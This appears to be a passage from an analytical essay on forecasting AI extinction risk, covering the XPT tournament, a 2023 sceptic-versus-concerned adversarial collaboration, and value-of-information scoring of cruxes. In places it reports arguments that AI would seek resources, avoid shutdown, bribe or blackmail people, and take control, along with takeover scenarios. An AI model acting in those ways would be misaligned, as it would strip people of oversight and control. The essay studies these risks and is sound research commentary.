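After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. In the tournament, the same respondents' median forecasts had been 0.225% and 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates when they assumed AGI.

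That conclusion is doubtful, because the later question asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. During the tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and experts from all fields at 6%. The answers that assumed AGI were also 1% and 6%. Some participants surely thought AGI would raise the risk, but much of the apparent increase could come from the change in wording.

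The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources than about risk. In surveys before and after the tournament, both gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks and of 100 new researchers' time. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). They put nuclear risk first only in the final survey, when the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. They may otherwise have favoured AI because they thought existing spending neglected it.

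### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that a reader quoted under Hadshar's post.

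Several participants blamed low engagement. One, writing under a pseudonym, said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion and that one member thought humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they come from several teams.

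The format probably made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. They assigned each person at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey also thought discussion yielded very little after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

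Some participants may not have known the arguments well enough to judge them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many had never properly encountered the case for AI extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes his suggestion that even the "AI experts" might include people who make robot arms. The tournament also had few specialists. Thirty AI experts divided among the nine teams that Hadshar quotes would give each team about three, and one team's rationale mentions "the team's AI expert" in the singular. Not all of these experts will have worked on machine learning, the branch of AI behind language models.

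McCluskey's experience suggests that a specialist could sometimes help. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different. McCluskey had the most success with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, they began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that this person had similar objections that never came up.

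Other critics thought the experts were the unrepresentative group. About 42% of experts from all fields had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out; one commenter on the announcement put the rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, their 3% estimate may be higher than a wider sample of AI experts would have given.

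The background materials may also have influenced the numbers. A reader of the working paper noticed that the materials listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Participants with no firm view might have stayed near that figure. Such effects were strong in the institute's separate survey of the public, where the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another that gave its examples as odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought that this mattered less for experts, who mostly had views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. An effect a hundred-thousandth as large would still be about the size of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction by 2100.

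A lack of time can't fully explain the disagreement. In a 2023 follow-up, 22 people spent eight weeks on AI risk alone, and Rosenberg and colleagues still found very little convergence.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

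Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would do on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

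| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) summed this up as "They were all wrong," which is a little harsh on the experts, who gave one of the results a 43.5% chance. But they gave all of these results less than even odds, and every surprise was in the direction of faster progress.

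Forecasts about green technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

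Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the third percentile.

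However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so insight gave forecasters little advantage. The scores are therefore limited evidence about anyone's ability to foresee a sudden break with the past, such as an AI catastrophe.

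The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule. Taking the median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. Most participants expected too little progress on the AI benchmarks, so the median was too low as well.

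### What the scores can't tell us about 2100

The superforecasters' larger errors on AI weaken one sceptical argument, that powerful AI would probably take too long to arrive. They don't vindicate the experts' higher estimates of risk, because a model can win a mathematics medal without having any reason or means to harm people. Even if superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own conditional forecasts would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 1%, which may include causes other than AI and is still well below the experts' estimates.

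All four AI results also depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would tend to get them all wrong, so the results are not independent tests.

The institute tested whether accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than other participants. Agreement on near-term questions makes such a link harder to find, because people who give similar answers get similar scores. Participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

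Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much either. Suppose a reader considers the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally credible. If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by then, the odds in favour of the superforecasters should rise by a factor of

(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

If humanity survived, the reader's confidence in the superforecasters would rise from 50% to just under 51%, because both groups thought survival very likely. The groups' catastrophe forecasts differ by more percentage points, but a century without an AI catastrophe would still raise the reader's confidence only to about 53%.

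Questions about the years in between can help more, and the next large set resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been much closer on how quickly AI would develop, but the two groups could still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

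## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with a project on AI risk alone. The institute wanted to find out why the project's 22 participants disagreed and which future events would change their minds. The project could also show whether low engagement and a shortage of specialists explained why the XPT had persuaded so few people.

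Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in March 2024. A 17-page peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, with two new authors. Its subtitle refers to exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the report's referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### Choosing people who disagreed

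The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" from the XPT. All had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their rationales and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the 11 "concerned" participants, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several of the concerned also had strong forecasting records.

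Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world's population stayed below a million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion (roughly 1% of its 2022 level).

The researchers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the researchers asked the sceptics to read the *Most Important Century* essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent reading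 or sessions on the sceptical case for the concerned participants, so the design gave the case for AI risk a better chance of persuading people than the case against it.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants on a call can't skim past an argument as easily as Delphi panellists reading the monitors' summary can, because the person who made the argument is waiting to hear it repeated.

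### Forecasts before and after

The table gives each group's forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned became less worried. Six of the 11 concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised a forecast just to correct a typo. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's unclear whether they became more worried as a group.

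The sceptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with why some concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six who did so cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to the risks. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the EU and the United States would probably adopt meaningful rules.

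Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another gave no explanation. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that wouldn't meet the project's definition of a catastrophe, and so hadn't necessarily become more optimistic.

The project had no control group like the one in RAND's early Delphi experiment, so nobody can say how much the same 22 people would have changed their views after eight weeks of just reading the news.

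The medians also don't show how close some members of the two groups were. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Those two were closer to each other than to the typical member of their own groups.

### Restating the other side's case

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough to understand each other's arguments. To test this, the researchers asked all participants in a closing survey for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own position with those its opponents gave for it. The table lists the arguments each group gave for its own position.

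| Argument | Made by | Among the main points the other side listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Sceptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| The case for risk is theory without real-life examples | Sceptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | Sceptics | No |
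| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Sceptics | No |
| Many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is improving very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend | Concerned | Yes |
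| Competition makes AI developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Nine matches out of twelve is good, and individual answers filled some of the gaps. Two of the concerned, for example, credited the sceptics with pointing out how long it takes to build a new technology into the economy. One sceptic did this well when putting the concerned side's case, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". The sceptics also credited the concerned with arguing that an outcome this bad justifies precautions even if it's unlikely, which the concerned hadn't emphasised themselves.

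However, the argument missing from the sceptics' list may be the most important one. Alex Lawsen, a participant in the project, noticed its absence when the researchers posted a summary online, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024). The concerned thought that survival would take a lot of things going right. Lawsen thought this described the dispute much better than the researchers' own explanation that one side trusted long theoretical arguments and the other didn't.

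The sceptics had heard the argument. In one call, a concerned participant told a sceptic that the future could go in many ways and that very few of them left humans alive. The survey asked for the *best* arguments, so a sceptic could have understood this one and left it out because it seemed weak.

The test as a whole mixes up what people understood with what they found impressive. The researchers also judged the match themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. It would have been more convincing to show the concerned a set of summaries, half of them written by sceptics, and see whether they could tell which were which.

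Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three of the concerned were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since the evidence is weaker for the concerned, who put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

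### The next few years and the next thousand

The two groups mostly still disagreed about the long-run risk when they assumed the same events by 2030, so their disagreement was not just about what would happen in the near term. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, but learning the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average.

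Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. The project's most surprising results came from a survey about the more distant future, which a participant suggested. The figures in the table are medians, and "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
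| AI causes extinction intentionally by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| At least one of a set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
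| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The set of bad outcomes included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the concerned see a 40% chance of something terrible over the next thousand years and the sceptics a 30% chance.

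That result is remarkable for two groups that differ by a factor of more than 100 on existential catastrophe by 2100, but it needs careful interpretation. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6% rather than 30%, because medians of separate questions don't have to sum to the median for the total. The set also combines extinction with a future in which everyone is alive and miserable, so the groups may have had different outcomes in mind. There is also little evidence about the year 2900, so similar answers could reflect a shared lack of information. A government deciding what to do this decade would care more about the rows for 2100, where the groups still disagree.

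Still, 7.6% before 2100 is high for people called sceptics, and more than 60 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe. Several of them disliked the label. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

The two groups disagreed most about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The threshold was AI having as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't regard this as a bad outcome, so the dates can't be read as predictions of disaster.

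The sceptics expected powerful AI this century, so the researchers reviewed their rationales and called three of them to learn what they thought would happen in the 350 years after that. One answer was that AI could take a very long time to master the last few percent of tasks, as with self-driving cars. Another was that AI would master physical work more slowly than mental work, and would need both to control resources. The sceptics also thought that AI might run out of useful training data, or that societies might decide not to use it widely. Two said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way people do.

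The concerned expected human-level AI to speed up AI research itself, which would shorten every later step. They also doubted that AI would need robots, because it could act through computer systems or bribe and blackmail people into doing things for it. The concerned gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics (11.2%) was below the lowest among the concerned (15%).

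The sceptics have good reasons to expect delays, but these explain a delay of decades better than one of centuries. Some of the gap is probably an artefact of the three "never" answers, which push the median later.

### Would an AI want everyone dead?

People who agree about powerful AI can still disagree about what it would try to do. The sceptics argued that an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, few of which would require getting rid of people. One thought that a superintelligent AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but no society has ever tried to kill every cockroach on Earth.

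The concerned replied that an AI wouldn't need to want people dead. Whatever its goal, more energy and raw materials would probably help it, as would having nobody around who could switch it off. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. One participant compared the result to how humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface without consulting other mammals. This is a decent answer to the cockroach example, since humans have wiped out many species they never set out to kill.

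Several sceptics accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but doubted it was likely, because nobody had demonstrated it in a real system. They also thought deception and violence had serious drawbacks, so a clever AI would often avoid them. One compared this to the way predators are careful about what they attack.

Another sceptical argument was that AI would learn human values because people would train it on human data. A concerned participant replied that a model could learn to imitate people's behaviour in training without acquiring whatever produces that behaviour in people, just as someone who predicts what an animal will do is probably not thinking the way the animal thinks. The model might then act quite differently in a new situation.

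This exchange took the argument further than most of the reasons in the Delphi studies did, because someone replied to what was actually argued. The replies didn't settle much, since both sides were describing what an AI might do, and in spring 2023 neither could point to a system that had done it at a dangerous scale.

### Is extinction the right question?

In a comment on Jhrosenberg and colleagues' post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the project's focus on extinction and collapse. Greenblatt was about as worried as the concerned group, but thought the project's definition covered only around a quarter of the existential catastrophes that could be expected from an AI takeover. AIs might seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the rest alive in a booming economy that the AIs control. Or they might gain legal rights, compete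 peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Humanity would lose control of its future in both cases, but the population would stay above a million and output above $1 trillion.

Josh Rosenberg, who led the project's write-up, replied that the team had initially wanted a broader definition but had struggled to write clear criteria for ideas such as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had also thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

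As a check, Rosenberg also pointed to the groups' forecasts of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics. This gap is larger in percentage points than the one on existential catastrophe, but the ratio between the medians falls from well over 100 to 32, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors seems to account for part of the sceptics' low numbers.

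The check covers Greenblatt's violent scenario if enough people die in it, but not the peaceful one. The question about AI displacing humans comes closer, but Greenblatt found it hard to interpret too, because it would also count a world in which people happily defer to trustworthy AI advisers or gradually merge with machines. Rosenberg agreed that it was "highly imperfect". The project therefore has no good measure of how much the two groups disagree about losing control to AI. This matters for the results because the participant who moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover appears in the table of forecasts to have moved slightly towards the sceptics.

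### Two ways to multiply

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which would have divided them on other subjects too. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out within decades, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humanity will carry on safely next to something much smarter than itself.

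One concerned participant explained the difference in terms of probability. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. The concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive and multiply those. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this choice. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

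0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Now suppose that survival requires four things to go right, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that humanity fails to survive is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

None of the steps looks unreasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of about 200. The sceptic's estimate is too low if some routes to extinction skip one of the four steps. If humanity could get one of the four things on the concerned side's list wrong and recover, that side's estimate is too high. Debating whether each step on each list is necessary would have been a good exercise for the video calls.

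The groups also cited different precedents. Sceptics mentioned the Y2K bug, which caused much more alarm than damage, while the concerned mentioned the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Everyone admitted that no precedent fits AI very well.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer all this as observations and say that a proper study of worldviews was beyond the project's scope. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, objected that a taste for long theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned favour such arguments on other questions too. If they favour them only on AI, they may be special pleading for an idea they're attached to. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, gave a more charitable explanation, which would account for the pattern without any difference in worldview. Anyone who predicts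 a break with history needs an argument with several steps to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can just point out that what they predict has never happened before.

Differences in personality might also explain the disagreement. The researchers noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. One commenter suggested that the concerned might be more open to strange ideas and quicker to see the world as dangerous, and that stable traits like these would explain why eight weeks of discussion made so little difference. This explanation is untested because the participants did not take a personality test.

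### Does it count against an argument that nobody budged?

Mathers thought that it did, and that it counted mainly against the concerned. Careful people with good forecasting records had spent many hours on the case for AI risk and had not been persuaded. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so this was a strong sign that the case wasn't good enough to be an exception. Mathers also thought that the concerned had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

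Lawsen replied that the researchers had picked these particular superforecasters because they were sceptical, so failing to persuade them was quite different from failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. Lawsen added that they had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several of the concerned had equal or better records. Mathers conceded the point about selection, but noted that the superforecasters in the less selective XPT had not been persuaded either. Sanders thought the result was still somewhat informative, because the sceptics could have started with low estimates and raised them by a few points as they found flaws in their reasoning.

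Sanders is right, but if a failure to persuade counts against the case for AI risk, it also counts against the sceptics' case. After weeks with able sceptics, at most one or two of the concerned seem to have lowered their forecasts because of an argument. Many participants had also known the main arguments for years, and someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change a forecast on hearing it again.

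The selection of participants also limits the project. The researchers chose the two groups for their distance from each other, so people in between, who might put the risk at 5% and find both cases partly persuasive, were mostly missing. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. All of the concerned were domain experts and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so it is impossible to separate the effects of people's views from those of their backgrounds.

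Recruitment through Open Philanthropy adds to the problem. Its staff suggested many of the concerned participants, some of the reading and one of the groups of visiting specialists. The concerned participants came largely from the effective altruism movement and may not represent other experts who worry about AI. The project therefore can't show what would happen if a sceptical machine-learning researcher spent 80 hours with a worried one. The way the concerned participants were chosen doesn't weaken their arguments, and the researchers needed people who could present the case well.

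### How often do scientists change their minds?

Adversarial collaborations are more common in psychology and economics, where rival researchers design an experiment together and agree in advance on what each theory predicts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects how the collaboration had gone. Tetlock also co-wrote the AI study.

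About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. A typical complicated answer was that the experiments had shown when each side's theory held. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent. Five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Despite this, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

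These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people but heard only from those whose projects had been published or nearly published, and they relied on people's memories of their own beliefs. Even so, researchers with new data from an experiment they had helped to design rarely abandoned their theories. The AI participants disagreed about the year 2100 and had no experiment to run, only arguments to offer each other, so it would have been surprising if they had changed their minds more than the scientists did.

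A simple count suggests that they did. Leaving out the corrected typo, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) changed their forecasts. This isn't a fair comparison with scientists' own reports of changing their minds, because a forecast can move by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a scientist who had shifted that little would probably report no change. Only 11 of the 15 moved towards the other side, and at least three of those were reacting to the news. Isch and colleagues recommend that future studies ask people for their beliefs before and after a collaboration. The AI project did that and also asked for reasons. Only those reasons show that the five-point fall among the concerned owed more to politicians than to sceptics.

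## How to measure which questions would change minds

Argument changed few forecasts in the 2023 project, so knowing which future events might change them also mattered. The researchers used two measures to compare the most promising of about 250 suggested cruxes. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person's belief should change, on average, after learning the answer to a question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs. An answer that changes both people's minds may also push them further apart, so the two measures can give opposite results.

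### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11 of the best ideas, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked participants for a "flash" forecast, meant to take about ten minutes. This produced 33 questions. Participants also spent about an hour each on four questions that were written more carefully. Three were new versions of flash questions, about AI disasters, American AI regulation and tests for dangerous abilities. The fourth was the question about 15% growth in the world economy by 2070. The other questions had deadlines around 2030.

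The researchers chose the 33 by judgement, before anyone had made forecasts on them, so the ideas they left out may include a better crux.

For each question, participants gave three numbers. These were the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, P(U); the chance that the crux event would happen, P(c); and a conditional forecast, P(U | c), the chance of catastrophe if the event did happen. Nobody gave a forecast for the case in which it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one from the other three:

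P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) ÷ (1 − P(c))

A concerned participant with the alias Yael, for example, put catastrophe at 22.9%, a crux event at 31.5%, and catastrophe given that event at 30.5%. These forecasts imply a 19.4% chance of catastrophe if the event does not happen.

The calculation relies on the rule that a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. One sceptic discovered this rule midway through the project. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their present forecast might be too low, and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%.

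Calculating the third forecast saved time but gave participants no chance to notice a mistake. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10%, the event at 50% and catastrophe given the event at 30% implies a −10% chance of catastrophe without the event. The researchers dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total. Smaller errors remained, and they matter most when the event is likely. If a participant puts catastrophe at 25% and the event at 80%, a forecast of 26% given the event implies 21% without it, while 28% implies only 13%.

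Participants could also read the conditional question in two ways. Suppose the United States passes strict AI rules by 2030. The rules might reduce the risk, but they might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force politicians to act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took both possibilities into account. A participant who would be more worried after the rules passed doesn't necessarily think the rules do harm, so a policymaker can't use these forecasts to estimate a policy's effect.

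### How VOI works

A question has little value to someone if neither answer would change their mind, or if they are already almost sure of the answer. VOI captures both by measuring how much uncertainty the answer should remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. VOI is the entropy of the present forecast minus the average entropy after learning the answer:

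VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U | not c))]

A question would have the highest possible VOI if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. That answer would remove all the uncertainty, so the maximum VOI is H(P(U)). Dividing a question's VOI by H(P(U)) gives its score as a share of that maximum. The table gives two worked examples from Rosenberg and colleagues.

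| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.811 bits | 0.0808 bits |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.769 bits | 0.0733 bits |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 5.2% | 9.3% |

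The event would be very good news for the concerned participant. If it doesn't happen, which is more likely, the forecast moves closer to 50%, leaving the participant more uncertain than before. Averaged over both outcomes, the participant's uncertainty still falls.

The report's Appendix 2 defines VOI slightly differently, as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new forecast has moved from the old one. The two definitions give the same result if the forecasts obey the consistency rule. The report's published maximum scores, 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, match the entropy formula with logarithms to base 10 instead of base 2. The shares are the same in either base. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use the entropy definition in *CruxBench*, a test of how well AI models find informative questions. They also repeat the institute's reason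 for preferring VOI to likelihood ratios, which is that the ratios ignore how likely the event is to happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But their raw score, KL divergence, is still almost nine times as large for the second move as for the first. As a share of the person's maximum score, the first move is about 5% and the second is less than 1%, so the shares fit the researchers' reasoning better.

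The two examples in the table are typical of the results for each participant's own best question. The median share was 5.29% among the concerned and 9.53% among the sceptics. These figures probably overstate how well the questions would do. Each participant's best question is the one with the highest of up to 37 rough scores, most of them based on ten minutes' thought, and a score picked that way tends to be partly luck.

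### What each side most wants to know

No question with a 2030 deadline came close to those shares across a whole group. The table gives the median share of the maximum VOI for some of the best ones.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
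| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause human extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would just copy their peers. They think a participant would more likely assume that new evidence had turned up and that it would persuade them too. That makes sense, but the result is of limited use because a research funder can't make superforecasters change their minds, and the question doesn't specify what evidence would.

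Neither group gave the other's authorities the same weight. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became much less worried. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and hadn't been convincing so far.

The other questions follow from each side's arguments. The concerned would learn a lot from progress on alignment, because they doubt that anyone can make powerful AI pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics who doubt that AI could kill everyone, or would seek power, would learn more from new lethal technologies or from an AI that had tried to take control of something.

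Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from the questions about peers, the groups' top cruxes don't overlap, but this depends on how the cruxes are ranked. The question about evaluators ranks eighth for the sceptics by raw VOI, but by share of the maximum it ranks second for them and in the top five for the concerned. Such rankings are also fragile because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, the sceptics' top question ranked above any given other question only about three quarters of the time, and much of the order further down looked like noise.

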